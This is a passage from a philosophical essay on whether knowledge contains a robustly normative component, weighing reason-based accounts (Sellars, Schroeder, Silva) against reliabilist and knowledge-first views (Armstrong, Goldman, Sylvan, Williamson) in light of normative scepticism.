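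The collapse argument is easier to resist if the entailment has some other explanation. Littlejohn, in *Knowledge and Normativity*, suggests that knowledge could relate to justification in the way utilitarians think having the best consequences relates to rightness. A simple utilitarian holds that, necessarily, the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness, so producing the most happiness entails being right. A moral sceptic who denies that any act is right will conclude that utilitarianism is false and that the entailment does not hold, rather than that no act ever produces the most happiness.

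Something similar could be true of knowledge. Schroeder considers a view on which it is rational to believe something if and only if you know it. (He rejects it, partly because it makes every false belief irrational.) This rule would explain why knowing something entails that it is rational to believe it, even if knowledge had no normative component. But a sceptic who denied that the rule had any robust authority could reject the entailment and still accept that we know things. The sceptic could not do this if having a reason were part of knowing.

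### Encroachment

Some philosophers think knowledge depends on practical matters in another way. Hughes defines pragmatic encroachment as the view that whether someone knows something depends partly on their practical situation, such as how much is at stake for them in being right. Suppose two people have read the same old timetable. One is going shopping and the other is going to hospital for an operation. On this view, the shopper might know that the train leaves at ten while the patient does not, although they have the same evidence. Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can make the same kind of difference. It might take more evidence to know that a colleague is a thief than to know that he is left-handed, because falsely believing he is a thief would wrong him.

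If there were no moral facts, moral encroachment alone would not imply that knowledge disappears. Suppose that knowledge normally requires evidence that makes a belief at least 95 per cent probable, and that the risk of wronging the colleague raises this threshold to 99 per cent. If nothing can wrong him, the threshold stays at 95 per cent. A true belief that he is a thief, with evidence that makes it 97 per cent probable, could then be knowledge, which the higher threshold would have ruled out. Practical stakes might not depend on normative facts if they consist only in what people want and what would happen to them if they were mistaken.

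The result is different if the threshold itself is normative. Hughes's argument for pragmatic encroachment concerns how much warrant people need for an action to be justified despite the possibility of error. Suppose that having enough evidence for knowledge means having enough to justify relying on the belief, and that this justification is robustly normative. If only the moral facts were missing, prudential reasons could still set a threshold. But if there were no robustly normative facts of any kind, no amount of evidence would be enough, and nobody would know anything. This follows from the link between knowledge and justified reliance, even if the threshold is the same for the shopper and the patient.

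## The case that knowledge contains a normative component

William guessed correctly that the coin would land tails, but he lacks something that a knower has. Philosophers who think knowledge has a normative component say he lacks a right, a justification or a reason. Their opponents say he lacks only a reliable connection with the facts, which a psychologist could describe without evaluating anyone.

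### Ayer, Sellars and Kim

In *Knowing as Having the Right to be Sure*, Ayer held that a person knows something if and only if it is true, they are sure of it, and they have the right to be sure. Someone who walks under a ladder may become convinced that misfortune is coming, and it may come, but superstition gave him no right to be sure. Ayer thought that a definition of knowledge should leave out the ways of earning this right, just as a definition of "good" should leave out our standards of goodness. Sceptics can then mean the same as everyone else by "know" and still argue that perception or memory never gives anyone the right to be sure.

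One of Ayer's own examples is a problem for a normative reading of his analysis. He says that if a man consistently predicted lottery results without using any method, we might well come to say that he knows which number will win, simply because of his success. His procedure and state of mind could be the same as a guesser's, except that we concede him the right to be sure. But if success alone can earn that right, a reliabilist can say that the success makes him a knower and that we grant him the right as a compliment. Having a right to be sure also does not entail having a reason to be sure, just as homeowners have the right to paint their doors green whether or not they have any reason to. The collapse argument needs reasons, so Ayer's analysis would not be enough to support it even if the right were robustly normative.

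The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made a stronger demand. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, he wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space of reasons, of justifying and being able to justify", rather than to describe it empirically. He thought analysing epistemic facts into non-epistemic ones was a mistake like the "naturalistic fallacy", the supposed error of defining ethical terms in naturalistic ones. In his main example, Jones looks at something green and says "This is green". A machine could respond to green objects just as reliably. For Jones's remark to express knowledge, Sellars says, Jones must also know that such remarks reliably indicate green objects in standard conditions.

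This seems to start a regress, since Jones presumably learned that his remarks are reliable by observing green things. Sellars answers that Jones only has to remember those earlier occasions now, and need not have known at the time that the things were green. This stops the regress, but it implies that small children who use colour words correctly do not yet know what colour anything is.

Animals raise the same difficulty. Littlejohn imagines a dog called Agnes on a rainy walk. She seems to know that it is raining, but she cannot justify anything, and it would be strange to say that she should or should not believe it. Littlejohn suggests that only creatures who can answer for their beliefs have justified or unjustified ones, in which case Agnes is a counterexample to Premise 1. If a defender restricted the premise to adult humans, the collapse argument would imply that Agnes knows that it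 is raining while her owner, walking in the same rain, does not, which is hard to believe. It seems better for the defender to say that Agnes has a reason, such as the rain she feels, and to give up Sellars's demand that knowers be able to state their reasons.

Jaegwon Kim's target was W. V. Quine, who wanted epistemologists to study, as part of psychology, how people get from sensory stimulation to theories about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalized Epistemology*, Kim objected that this is a strikingly different topic from the old one. In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988), he argued that without a normative concept of justification we lose the very concept of knowledge. Truth and belief are not specifically epistemic, so if we take justification out of the traditional analysis, nothing specifically epistemic is left. Kim also claimed that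 we cannot even ascribe beliefs to people without a normative concept of rationality. (If this means that having beliefs requires normative facts, normative scepticism threatens belief as well as knowledge, and the collapse sceptic cannot keep even true beliefs.)

Kim's charge of changing the subject is fair against a psychology that leaves out the question of which beliefs are knowledge. It is weaker against reliabilists, who still ask that question but answer it differently. They can reject a normative account of knowledge and still be studying knowledge, just as chemists who gave up phlogiston went on studying fire. To show that reliabilists have changed the subject, Kim would first have to show that knowledge requires justification in a normative sense, which they deny.

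Silva (2021) points out in *Basic knowledge and the normativity of knowledge* that sceptics have typically argued that we lack sufficient reasons for some class of beliefs, and concluded that those beliefs are not knowledge. That inference makes sense only if knowledge depends on reasons. This is some evidence about how philosophers have understood knowledge, but not every sceptical argument follows this pattern. The brain-in-a-vat argument, for instance, has no premise about reasons.

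### Clairvoyants and misleading evidence

Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, published in 1980, is the best-known attempt to show that reliability is not enough for knowledge. Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance about certain subjects, but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, or about whether he has one. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. He has no other evidence about where the President is. BonJour argues that Norman is being irrational, because from Norman's own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch. He concludes that Norman does not know where the President is, however reliable the hunch may be.

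Many people share this judgement, though Ayer's view of the lottery predictor suggests that not everyone does, and Ayer himself expected disagreement about his case. Even if Norman does not know, that may not be because he lacks a reason. The child who recognises her mother's face has no evidence that face recognition is reliable either, yet we readily say that she knows who it is, so something else must separate her from Norman. It might be that she has an experience of how the face looks, which could be her reason. Or it might be that her ability developed through learning and works together with her other abilities, whereas Norman's belief simply appears. If everyone were born clairvoyant and used the power from infancy as we use our eyes, we would be much less tempted to deny that they knew things by it. That case differs from Norman's in the history of the power, and a reliabilist can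 add a condition about that history without mentioning reasons.

Misleading evidence is a harder problem for reliabilists. Another of BonJour's clairvoyants, Samantha, also believes correctly that the President is in New York, but she ignores news reports and television pictures that place him in Washington, all of them part of an official hoax. Schroeder's case involves ordinary eyesight. Stan is driving through normal countryside but believes that most of the apparent barns there are façades. He looks at a real barn and still believes that it is a barn. His eyes work perfectly, his belief is true, and it could not easily have been false. Yet he doesn't seem to know that it is a barn, and the only thing wrong is that his other beliefs make it irrational for him to trust his eyes.

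One reliabilist response, from Alvin Goldman, adds the condition that the person must have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Stan fails this condition if he could have taken proper account of his belief about the façades. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio defends a bolder response, on which people in such cases can keep their knowledge even though it is unreasonable of them to go on believing. On her view, we deny that Stan knows because we disapprove of a way of managing beliefs that would usually lead people astray. That explanation works well for someone who stubbornly ignores the evidence against them, but she must still accept the odd-sounding remark "Stan knows that it is a barn, but he shouldn't believe it".

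Suppose, though, that misleading evidence does destroy knowledge, and does so by giving people reasons not to believe. This shows that a knower must have no strong reasons against the belief, but not that a knower must have a reason for it. The difference matters a great deal for the collapse argument, because if there were no reasons at all, there would be no reasons against believing anything, and nothing would take Stan's knowledge away. Taken alone, these cases would lead a normative sceptic to say that Stan knows more than we thought.

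### Knowledge as belief for sufficient reason

Schroeder's *Knowledge Is Belief for Sufficient (Objective and Subjective) Reason* analyses knowledge in a way that does require reasons in favour of the belief. An objective reason is a fact that supports a belief or action, whether or not anyone is aware of it. If Max is smiling alone in his room, that is an objective reason to believe he is happy. A subjective reason is something a person believes or seems to perceive, and it can be false. Bernie, who thinks his glass of petrol is a gin and tonic, has good subjective reasons to take a sip but a decisive objective reason not to.

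Schroeder takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that knowledge is belief for reasons that are both subjectively and objectively sufficient. On this view, reasons are sufficient if they are at least as good as the opposing reasons. Subjective sufficiency makes the belief rational, and objective sufficiency makes it correct. The analysis has no separate condition for truth, because Schroeder assumes that the falsity of a claim is always a conclusive objective reason not to believe it.

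This handles Gettier's original case easily. Smith's reason for his belief about the man with ten coins is that Jones will get the job. This is rational for him to believe but false, so it cannot be an objective reason.

The analysis also explains why there seem to be two ways of losing knowledge. Suppose a doctor believes that a certain operation helps breast cancer patients because she has read one study. If good research elsewhere suggests otherwise, she does not know that the operation helps, even if it does and she has never heard of that research. Nor does she know this if she has read the research and ignored it. The strong reasons against her belief are facts in the first case and things she believes in the second. Schroeder thinks that whatever can defeat knowledge by being true can also defeat it by being believed. We should expect this if the reasons for a belief must outweigh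 the reasons against it both among the facts and among the things the person believes.

Earlier philosophers found it hard to say which facts take knowledge away. Peter Klein proposed in 1971 that people know something if it is true and evident to them, and no truth would have stopped it being evident if they had learned it. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off. Normally you would know that Tom stole a book, but you don't if he has an identical twin, Tim. If Tim was due to get married in another state that day, though, it seems you know after all. Klein's test gives the wrong answer here, because learning only about the twin would still have undermined your belief. Further facts can keep changing whether you know, indefinitely. Perhaps Tim called off the wedding to elope to Bali, but the airlines had cancelled all the flights there.

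Schroeder replies that reasons behave like this everywhere. The fact that telling Kenny something would be a lie is usually a weighty reason not to tell him. It matters much less while you are playing *Diplomacy*, a game in which players expect to be lied to. But it matters again, even in the game, if Kenny is your husband and the last such lie led to a bitter fight. We already need to explain how one consideration can change the weight of another, and an analysis of knowledge that mentions sufficient reasons can rely on whatever explanation we find.

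Whiting (2015) raises the best-known objection to Schroeder's analysis in *Knowledge Is Not Belief for Sufficient (Objective and Subjective) Reason*. Suppose Fran stops by chance at the only real barn in a county full of façades and believes that it is a barn. Most epistemologists say she doesn't know this, because she could easily have stopped at a façade. Schroeder explains that the surrounding façades weaken her reason, which is that the building looks like a barn. But Fran is also in a field with no façades in it. If she learned about both the county and the field, she could reasonably trust her eyes again. So by Schroeder's own account of how reasons gain and lose weight, her reason is sufficient and she knows that the building is a barn.

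Schroeder (2015, *In Defense of the Kantian Account of Knowledge*) accepted that his explanation had failed and offered another, on which Fran's reason is that she *sees that* there is a barn. In a county full of façades she doesn't count as seeing that there is a barn, even though she is looking at one. Her reason is therefore false, like Smith's, and no further fact about the field can restore it. This answers Whiting, but a theory of perception must still explain why Fran fails to see that there is a barn. If the explanation is that her eyes could easily have misled her, then she differs from an ordinary driver in the way reliabilists would have said anyway.

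Schroeder argues that understanding knowledge in terms of reasons explains a lot with a few ideas that we need elsewhere. He doesn't offer a general argument that we have to understand it this way. His case also depends on his claim that people can have reasons without already knowing or justifiably believing anything, since otherwise the analysis would be circular. The strength of such an argument depends on how much better its explanation is than rival ones, and the revision for Fran reduces that advantage.

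### Causal and reliability theories

In *Is Knowledge Normative?*, Schroeder asks what follows if knowledge belongs in the same family as rationality, goodness and obligation. Some theories say that knowledge is wholly a matter of causation, reliability or carrying information. He has no general objection to such theories and is sympathetic to explaining the normative in natural terms, but he says that nobody thinks goodness or obligation consists in reliability. If knowledge consists in one kind of natural fact and obligation in a completely different kind, it is hard to see what common feature makes them both normative. He concludes that causal and reliability theories are best understood as denying that knowledge is normative.

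This does not refute those theories, because their supporters can accept that knowledge isn't normative. But it makes it hard to hold that knowledge is both normative and nothing more than reliability. One could reply that normative properties share a role rather than a nature. Arsenic and snake venom are very different substances, but both are poisons because of what they do. Knowledge and obligation might likewise be normative because of how they guide people. Schroeder would probably answer that this makes knowledge important for what we should do without making it normative, since death is also important for what we should do but isn't normative.

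Schroeder also argues more directly from the claim that it is always rational to believe what you know. Suppose that Amy knows that it is raining. If her knowledge made it rational for her to believe this, then in at least some such cases it would not have been rational if she had not known. But there are four ways she might have failed to know. If it had not been raining, it would usually still have been rational to believe that it was, given the same evidence. If she had not formed the belief, it would still have been rational to form it. If she had been in a Gettier case, her belief would still have been rational. The only other possibility is that it was not rational for her to believe that it was raining, and the rationality of a belief cannot explain itself. Schroeder infers that rationality helps to make Amy's belief knowledge, instead of the other way round.

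The argument does not account for the possibility that a single thing explains both knowledge and rational belief. Seeing the rain might give Amy knowledge that it is raining and also make it rational for her to believe it, without her rationality being part of her knowledge.

Schroeder looks for the best rival explanation and suggests a rule that you may believe something only if you are not in a position to know that you don't know it. Knowledge always satisfies this rule. Smith's belief does too, because he cannot tell that he is in a Gettier case, so the rule correctly allows rational beliefs that fall short of knowledge. But people can usually tell when they don't yet believe something, and so can tell that they don't know it. The rule would therefore forbid them to draw even obvious new conclusions. Changing the rule to concern what you are in a position to know, rather than what you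 know, avoids this problem but permits beliefs with bad foundations. Ingrid was in a position to know that the neighbourhood was dangerous, so the new rule would allow the belief she formed because of the black cat. Schroeder says he has not shown these problems to be insoluble, and he does not claim to have settled whether knowledge is normative.

His conclusion would also be of limited use in the collapse argument. He uses "normative" to mean the opposite of "descriptive", and counts rationality as normative in this broad sense. He mentions that Niko Kolodny denies there is always a reason to be rational, and says that this is a separate question. So even if rationality is part of knowledge, it takes a further argument to show that knowledge involves reasons with robust authority.

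### Knowledge without apparent reasons

Close your eyes and consider whether your legs are crossed. You know the answer, but you probably didn't work it out from a tickle or a sensation. Elizabeth Anscombe drew attention to knowledge of this kind, and Littlejohn uses it to argue that people can know things without having reasons for them. Silva collects several other examples:

- Self-evident truths. John Turri finds it highly implausible that people need a reason in order to know that they exist.
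- Forgotten evidence. Many people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but have no idea where they learned it.
- Chicken sexing. Trainees guess the sex of chicks from photographs and are told when they are right. They gradually become accurate, but cannot say what they are going by.

Silva calls all such cases basic knowledge. They are a serious problem for the view that knowing is partly a matter of believing for sufficient reasons, because they are so ordinary. (Chicken sexing is less ordinary, but the other examples don't depend on it.)

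One response is that it always *seems* to you that your legs are crossed, and this seeming is your reason for believing it. Silva doubts this response. If a seeming is separate from the belief, a person could have an equally reliable belief about their legs without any seeming, and reliabilists would still call it knowledge. If the seeming is the belief, or part of it, then the belief has to justify itself.

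Silva's own solution starts from the idea that reasons are facts, not states of mind. A fact becomes one of your reasons when you are in a position to be aware of it and can reliably use it as a reason. He takes awareness to be roughly a true representation that is not true by accident, and he argues that it is distinct from knowledge. When you look up at a ceiling, you are visually aware that it is there before you form any belief, and that fact is your reason to believe it is there. With your crossed legs, you are not aware of the fact before you believe it. The belief itself makes you aware that your legs are crossed, and so makes that fact available as a reason for the belief.

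Silva answers the worry that this is circular by distinguishing what justifies the belief from what gives you access to the justification. The fact about your legs justifies the belief, and the belief only gives you access to that fact. Sylvan raises a different charge of circularity. He holds that people possess reasons because they know things, so knowledge cannot depend on possessing reasons. Silva replies that awareness is enough for possessing a reason, and that awareness does not depend on knowledge.

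It is harder to see how you could believe that your legs are crossed *for* a reason that you had only once you believed it, since people normally have a reason first and then respond to it. Silva offers two possible answers. The first is that knowledge requires having sufficient reasons but not believing for them, which he regards as a small concession. The second is that the belief responds to the fact in a minimal sense, because it is no accident that you hold it when it is true. The first answer is safer. Almost any reliable belief about the world responds to a reason in the minimal sense, so on the second answer, the requirement that knowers believe for reasons adds little to what reliabilists already accept.

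Norman is a difficult case for this solution. His belief that the President is in New York is true, and not by accident, so on Silva's account it seems to make him aware of the fact and to give him a conclusive reason. If so, Norman is in the same position as you are with your legs, and BonJour's case no longer supports the view that knowledge requires reasons. Silva does say that adults usually have some idea of what their abilities are, and are not surprised that they can tell where their hands are. Norman has no such idea about his clairvoyance. But if this background knowledge is necessary, Sellars's requirement applies again, and it follows that small children do not know where their own hands are.

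Silva shows that someone who thinks knowledge requires reasons can accept basic knowledge. It is less clear that the reasons help make the belief knowledge. If there were no normative facts, your belief that your legs are crossed would still be true, come from the same bodily ability, and be no accident. The only difference would be that the fact that they are crossed no longer counted in favour of believing it, and it is hard to see why that should stop you from knowing it.

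## The case that knowledge is a non-normative relation

A thermometer stuck at 15 degrees is right whenever it happens to be 15 degrees outside, while a working one is right because the temperature moves its column. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that knowledge which doesn't rest on inference differs from lucky true belief in much the same way. On his 1973 account, someone who knows in this way that it is cold has a belief that, as a matter of natural law, they would not have unless it were cold. A physicist can find out whether a thermometer follows the temperature without asking whether anything ought to be the case. If Armstrong was right, a psychologist could find out in a similar way whether someone knows something, and it is unclear why knowledge should require a reason to believe.

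### Natural relations between minds and facts

In a passage on Information Philosopher's *Hilary Kornblith* page, Kornblith writes that Armstrong's book also introduced the word "externalism" into epistemology. Other externalists agreed that knowing is a natural relation but disagreed about which one. In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed a causal connection. In one example, a hiker sees solidified lava and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, a causal chain runs from the eruption to his belief, and he knows that it happened. If someone cleared away the original lava and a prankster later scattered some more, the hiker's belief is true but isn't knowledge. Fred Dretske explained knowledge in terms of information instead. A doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if, in the circumstances, it would not ring unless someone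 were there. A person knows that someone is there if this information causes them to believe it.

Goldman later turned from causes to reliable processes, and in 1979 he based a theory of *justified* belief on reliability. As Sylvan notes, he had earlier argued that someone who has forgotten their evidence can have knowledge without justification. He may have changed his mind because he came to think that a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot offer a justification. Reliabilists can therefore agree about which natural relation matters and still disagree about whether to call it justification.

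In *Knowledge needs no justification* (2008), Kornblith argued that we would understand both knowledge and justification better if we stopped treating justification as a condition of knowledge. His view of knowledge comes largely from research on animal behaviour. He argues that a concept of knowledge emerges from this research, and he uses it to test the concepts that philosophers have offered. A biologist might, for example, explain how a jay gets through the winter by saying that it knows where it buried its acorns. Stephens explains in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* that Kornblith takes knowledge to be a natural kind, a real grouping in nature, like water, that we could investigate without first settling what the word means.

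Richard Foley proposed a "trial separation" between the theory of knowledge and the theory of justified belief, which would remove a familiar conflict. Stewart Cohen, whom Littlejohn quotes, imagines that a demon has made all our perception and memory unreliable without our noticing. We would still have all the reasons for our beliefs that we have now, so it seems wrong to call those beliefs unjustified. That suggests that justification doesn't require reliability, while knowledge does seem to require something like it. If both theories have to use the same property, one of these judgments must be rejected. If the theories are separate, the demon's victims can have justified beliefs that aren't knowledge, and chicken sexers can know things without being justified in believing them.

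Separating knowledge from justification would help a normative sceptic. If they are different subjects, someone could give up all justification without giving up knowledge.

### Animals, small children and forgotten evidence

Littlejohn's dog Agnes, who knows that it is raining but cannot answer for her beliefs, is the simplest counterexample to Premise 1. In *Externalism Explained*, Littlejohn adds an argument that creatures like her have knowledge. If Agnes's reason for going to the kitchen was that the pie was ready, then she knew that the pie was ready. This could be true of Agnes whether she is the baker or a dog. "Reason" here means what moved her. A fact can move someone even if no fact counts in favour of anything, so a normative sceptic can use this argument too.

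Small children raise the same difficulty. Graham (2023), in *Does Knowledge Entail Justification?*, discusses Robert Audi's view that a belief is justified only if the believer could cite grounds for it, with some grasp of why they are grounds. A toddler whose father tells her that the stove is hot can know that it is, but she has no idea what makes someone's word worth trusting. On Audi's view, her belief is neither justified nor unjustified, because the standard doesn't yet apply to her. Audi thinks that adults who have forgotten all their evidence for something, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, can still know it, but that they have lost their justification because they can no longer cite the evidence. He also imagines a man with an implanted, reliable ability to repair lawnmowers, together with true beliefs about each step. The man might "just know" what to do next without being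 able to say anything in favour of it.

Graham accepts the verdicts on animals, small children and forgotten evidence but thinks they depend on one sense of "justification". In another ordinary sense, to be justified is to meet a standard, and a thing can do that without being able to show it. A printed page is justified when its lines end at the margin, and an action can be legal even if the person who did it knows no law. Reliabilists such as Goldman use the word in this way when they say that a toddler's beliefs are justified. In this broader sense, it is much less clear that anyone can know something without justification. (The lawnmower man remains a hard case, though Graham suggests that we might doubt whether he knows.)

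Graham's distinction is a problem for the collapse argument as well as for its critics, because the argument needs "justification" to mean the same thing in Premises 1 and 2. If it means an ability to cite grounds, Premise 2 is plausible, since grounds are reasons, but toddlers and dogs are counterexamples to Premise 1. If it means meeting a standard, Premise 1 is plausible but Premise 2 is not. A page can meet the printer's standard even though there is no reason for it to do anything, and a belief might similarly meet a standard of reliability even though there is no reason to hold it.

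A defender needs a third sense, and saying that there is justification for a belief might just mean that something counts in favour of it, whether or not the believer could say what. The father's warning counts in favour of the toddler's belief that the stove is hot, even though she couldn't explain why. This reading makes Premise 2 trivially true and allows toddlers to satisfy Premise 1, but it also makes Premise 1 a substantial claim. Everyone can agree that the toddler heard a reliable speaker and believed him. The defender has to show that she would not know that the stove is hot unless the warning also counted in favour of her belief.

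Another defence is that animal and human knowledge are different kinds of thing, so conclusions about what dogs know don't apply to humans. Kornblith concedes that this has some initial plausibility. Ernest Sosa similarly distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge, which also involves a grasp of how one knows. Sylvan objects that much distinctively human thinking does not involve reflection on our own beliefs. A mathematician in the middle of a proof thinks about numbers, and would probably do worse if she kept stopping to assess her own epistemic position. People, unlike dogs, can also reason, but it doesn't follow that a person and a dog who both notice the rain stand in different relations to it.

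### What could explain the entailment

Sylvan thinks these cases should change our view of why knowledge and justification go together. He argues against the view that knowledge itself has a normative nature. He counts three groups of properties as normative: being permissible, right or wrong; being good, virtuous or otherwise valuable; and deserving blame, praise or an excuse. Anything that partly consists in one of these properties is also normative. Knowledge doesn't obviously belong to any of the three groups, so if it is normative, it must be because it partly consists in a property that does.

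The usual argument that knowledge has a normative component starts from the claim that knowing something entails being justified in believing it. This entailment doesn't show that justification is a part of knowledge, so a more careful version says that a normative component best explains the entailment. Sylvan answers that, in the cases above, knowledge seems to explain justification instead. If someone is justified in believing that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, this is more plausibly because they remember the date, and so know it, than the other way round.

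He thinks that people can be justified in believing something they don't know, so he does not conclude that justification always comes from knowledge. He proposes instead that knowledge and justification both depend on something else. Suppose you see that the kettle is boiling. Your visual system represents the kettle as boiling, and the representation is accurate because a reliable capacity of that system is at work. Roughly, your knowledge consists in these facts, none of which is normative. But the exercise of that capacity also makes your belief justified, much as being pleasant makes an experience good. The capacity can do this without having justification as a part, just as pleasantness can make an experience good without having goodness as a part.

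Inference works similarly. Someone who knows that the streets are wet and infers that it has rained has a sufficient reason for the conclusion. On Sylvan's view, they know it has rained because they know the streets are wet and because wet streets indicate rain. The wet streets are also a reason to believe this, but for Sylvan that is a further fact and not part of what their knowledge consists in.

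Sylvan later qualifies this by adding that to have a fact as a reason, a person needs both access to the fact and some sensitivity to what it supports. Suppose a theorem follows from axioms you know, but only by a proof too difficult for any human. Knowing the axioms doesn't give you a reason to believe the theorem. The simplest animals may have access to facts without this sensitivity, in which case they know things without having reasons. So he accepts that knowledge entails justification for creatures who can reason, but doubts that it does for other creatures.

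This means that he does not give the normative sceptic a counterexample to Premise 1 among adult humans. Merely denying that justification is part of knowledge doesn't help the sceptic either, since the collapse argument needs only the claim that knowledge entails justification. Sylvan's explanation of this entailment does help. On his account, human knowledge entails justification because certain natural facts make beliefs justified. A normative sceptic denies that natural facts make anything justified, and so has no grounds for accepting the entailment, but the natural facts still obtain. Sylvan believes in reasons, so he has no need to give up the entailment. But someone who accepts his account of knowledge and stops believing in reasons can give up Premise 1 instead of giving up knowledge.

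### Three arguments against a normative component

Showing that the entailment has another explanation leaves open that knowledge has a normative part anyway. Sylvan gives three arguments that it doesn't.

Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are ways of knowing, just as being scarlet is a way of being red. Scarlet things have whatever being red consists in, so if knowledge had a normative part, seeing and remembering would have it too. But they look like ordinary psychological states. Critics reply that people can see that something is so without knowing it. For example, Stan, who thinks that most of the local barns are façades, arguably sees that there is a barn in front of him but doesn't know it. Sylvan isn't persuaded by such cases, but he also offers a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "see". Common substitutes for "knows", such as "recognises", "apprehends"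 and "is aware", sound no more normative than "remembers". If knowledge were normative, it would be strange for our language to show so little sign of it.

This is some evidence about how we think of knowledge. But the word "water" doesn't reveal that water contains hydrogen either, and a normativist could say that recognising something has a hidden normative part. Sylvan answers that chemistry can reveal what water is made of because water has an underlying structure, whereas it would be very odd if knowledge had a normative part that nobody could find by thinking about the concept. He therefore rejects Kornblith's comparison of knowledge with water, though both think knowledge is non-normative. Sylvan's answer faces a problem, because Sellars and Kim did think about the concept and believed they had found something normative in it.

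The second argument works by elimination. Animals know things, but they have no permissions and deserve no blame, so knowledge cannot contain permissibility or blamelessness. Mice are not open-minded or intellectually courageous, so it cannot contain those virtues either. The remaining candidate is intellectual virtue in Sosa's thin sense, a disposition to get things right. But if that is all a virtue is, the word "virtue" adds nothing to the analysis. Knowledge may be good without goodness being one of its components.

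Sosa has said more recently that only some dispositions to get things right are competences of the relevant sort. An archer can be skilled even if she misses in a gale or when she is drunk. Perhaps we need a value judgement to decide which conditions count. Sylvan points out that we call matches flammable even though they don't light without oxygen, and that we don't suppose flammability is normative. Sosa says that no neat formula specifies the right conditions, and that we grasp them tacitly, as we grasp what is polite. The comparison gives the normativist only a little support, because politeness has only formal authority and a moral sceptic can believe in it.

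The third argument is the charge of circularity that Silva tried to answer. Sylvan bases it on a distinction between justification and excuse. If everything suggests that a drink laced with arsenic is a life-saving medicine, that may excuse someone who drinks it, but on Sylvan's view only real reasons that the person possesses can justify anything. If possessing a reason depends on knowledge, so does justification, and knowledge cannot also depend on justification. The argument therefore depends on the claim that awareness of a fact, which Silva thinks is enough for possessing it as a reason, amounts to knowing it.

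Sylvan does not think any of the three arguments would be enough by itself. The second seems the best, because it doesn't rely on a disputed theory of seeing or of possessing reasons, though it does assume that animals know things in the same sense as we do. If they do, the burden is on the normativist to name a property that mice have, that knowledge requires, and that would disappear if there were no reasons.

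### Knowledge as a mental state

Timothy Williamson agrees that justification is not part of knowledge, but for a different reason. He thinks knowing is a mental state in its own right and is not made up of simpler conditions. On his view, seeing that something is true, remembering that it is true, and other mental states that a person can be in only if it is true are all ways of knowing it.

He nevertheless holds that knowledge entails justification, and he explains justification through knowledge. Littlejohn sets out two of the principles involved. The first is that a person's evidence consists of exactly what they know. If someone knows that the shop is shut, that fact is part of their evidence, so the probability on their evidence that the shop is shut is 1. The second is that people should believe only what they know. A knower's belief meets this standard and so is in good order, while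 a false belief can at best be excusable.

Lotteries give some support to this order of explanation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* explains, it seems that you cannot be justified in believing that your ticket has lost just because the odds were against it, but you can be if you read the result in a newspaper. Probability need not explain the difference, since in a large enough lottery the chance that your ticket has won is smaller than the chance of a misprint. An obvious difference is that you can come to know that you have lost from the newspaper, but not from the odds. Alexander Bird proposes a way to explain justification in terms of knowledge without counting every false belief as unjustified. According to Littlejohn, Bird holds that a judgement is justified if someone in the same mental states could have made a corresponding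 judgement and thereby known something.

None of this settles whether the normative sceptic can keep Williamson's kind of knowledge. Showing that a property is unanalysable doesn't show that it is non-normative. G. E. Moore, for example, thought that goodness was both unanalysable and normative. Sylvan says only that people who accept Williamson's view *could* coherently treat knowledge as no more normative than other mental states. If they do, a sceptic can reject the authority of the rule that we should believe only what we know, and still accept that there are states of knowing. The sceptic can also accept that known facts make other claims probable, but deny that this gives anyone a reason to believe them. If knowledge is instead one of the basic normative properties, the sceptic has to reject it along with the others.

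### Reading a thermometer without reasons

Suppose that the normative sceptic is right about our world, and that Maya looks at a working thermometer outside her kitchen window. It reads 3 degrees, and she comes to believe that it is 3 degrees outside. (Many believers in normative facts think that the natural facts guarantee them, in which case no world could be just like ours but without reasons. The sceptic claims that our own world is like that.) A good deal is the same as we always thought:

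- Maya's belief is true.
- The cold causes her belief, by way of the thermometer and her eyes.
- Her method is reliable, since beliefs that she forms by reading this thermometer are nearly always true.
- She is sensitive to error. If it had been 9 degrees, she would have believed that it was 9 degrees, and if the thermometer had read 60, she would have suspected a fault and gone outside to check.
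- The reading makes it much more probable that it is 3 degrees than it would otherwise have been.
- Her belief is useful to her. She brings in her tomato plants before the frost, as she wanted to.

Nothing counts in favour of Maya's belief. She is neither required to believe the thermometer's reading nor justified in believing it. If her neighbour ignores his own thermometer and draws a number from a hat, he will usually be wrong about the temperature, but there is no robust sense in which he ought to have believed something else. When Maya goes outside to check a reading of 60, she does it because she is disposed to, not because there is a reason for her to check.

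There is reason to think Maya knows that it is 3 degrees. She satisfies the conditions that Armstrong, Dretske and Goldman set for knowledge, and those that Sylvan sets for knowledge by perception. William's guess about how the coin would land had no connection with the coin, and he would have believed the same thing if it had come up heads. Maya's belief, by contrast, follows the temperature. A friend who asked her about the frost would probably get a correct answer, and would do no better by asking someone whose belief also had robust authority.

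One might object that the sceptic is not entitled to keep Maya's sensitivity to error. Perhaps it consists in her recognising that a reading of 60 is a *reason* to doubt the thermometer, which she cannot do if there are no reasons. Littlejohn describes knowledge as a relation that might hold when a fact can "rationally guide" an animal's responses, and the word "rationally" could imply that there are reasons. But a reading can move Maya to doubt the thermometer without really being a reason to doubt it. Even if she mistakenly thinks of readings as reasons, her mistake is about reasons and not about the temperature, so her beliefs about the temperature will still change when the temperature does. The objection succeeds only against an account on which a person cannot know anything unless the facts that guide them also count in favour of what they believe, and a reliabilist need not accept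 such an account.

So a sceptic can say that Maya knows the temperature but isn't justified in believing it. This sounds wrong, and it would mean that someone could know that the error theory is true without having any reason to believe it. Côté-Bouchard and Littlejohn (2018), in *Knowledge, reason, and errors about error theory*, defend a position that avoids these results. They agree that an error theory about epistemic claims may well be untenable, and that our ordinary claims about knowledge and justification are not systematically mistaken. But they argue that the truth of these claims doesn't depend on whether there are any robustly normative facts. Maya can then be justified, in the ordinary sense, in believing that it is 3 degrees, even if there are no robustly normative facts about what she should believe.

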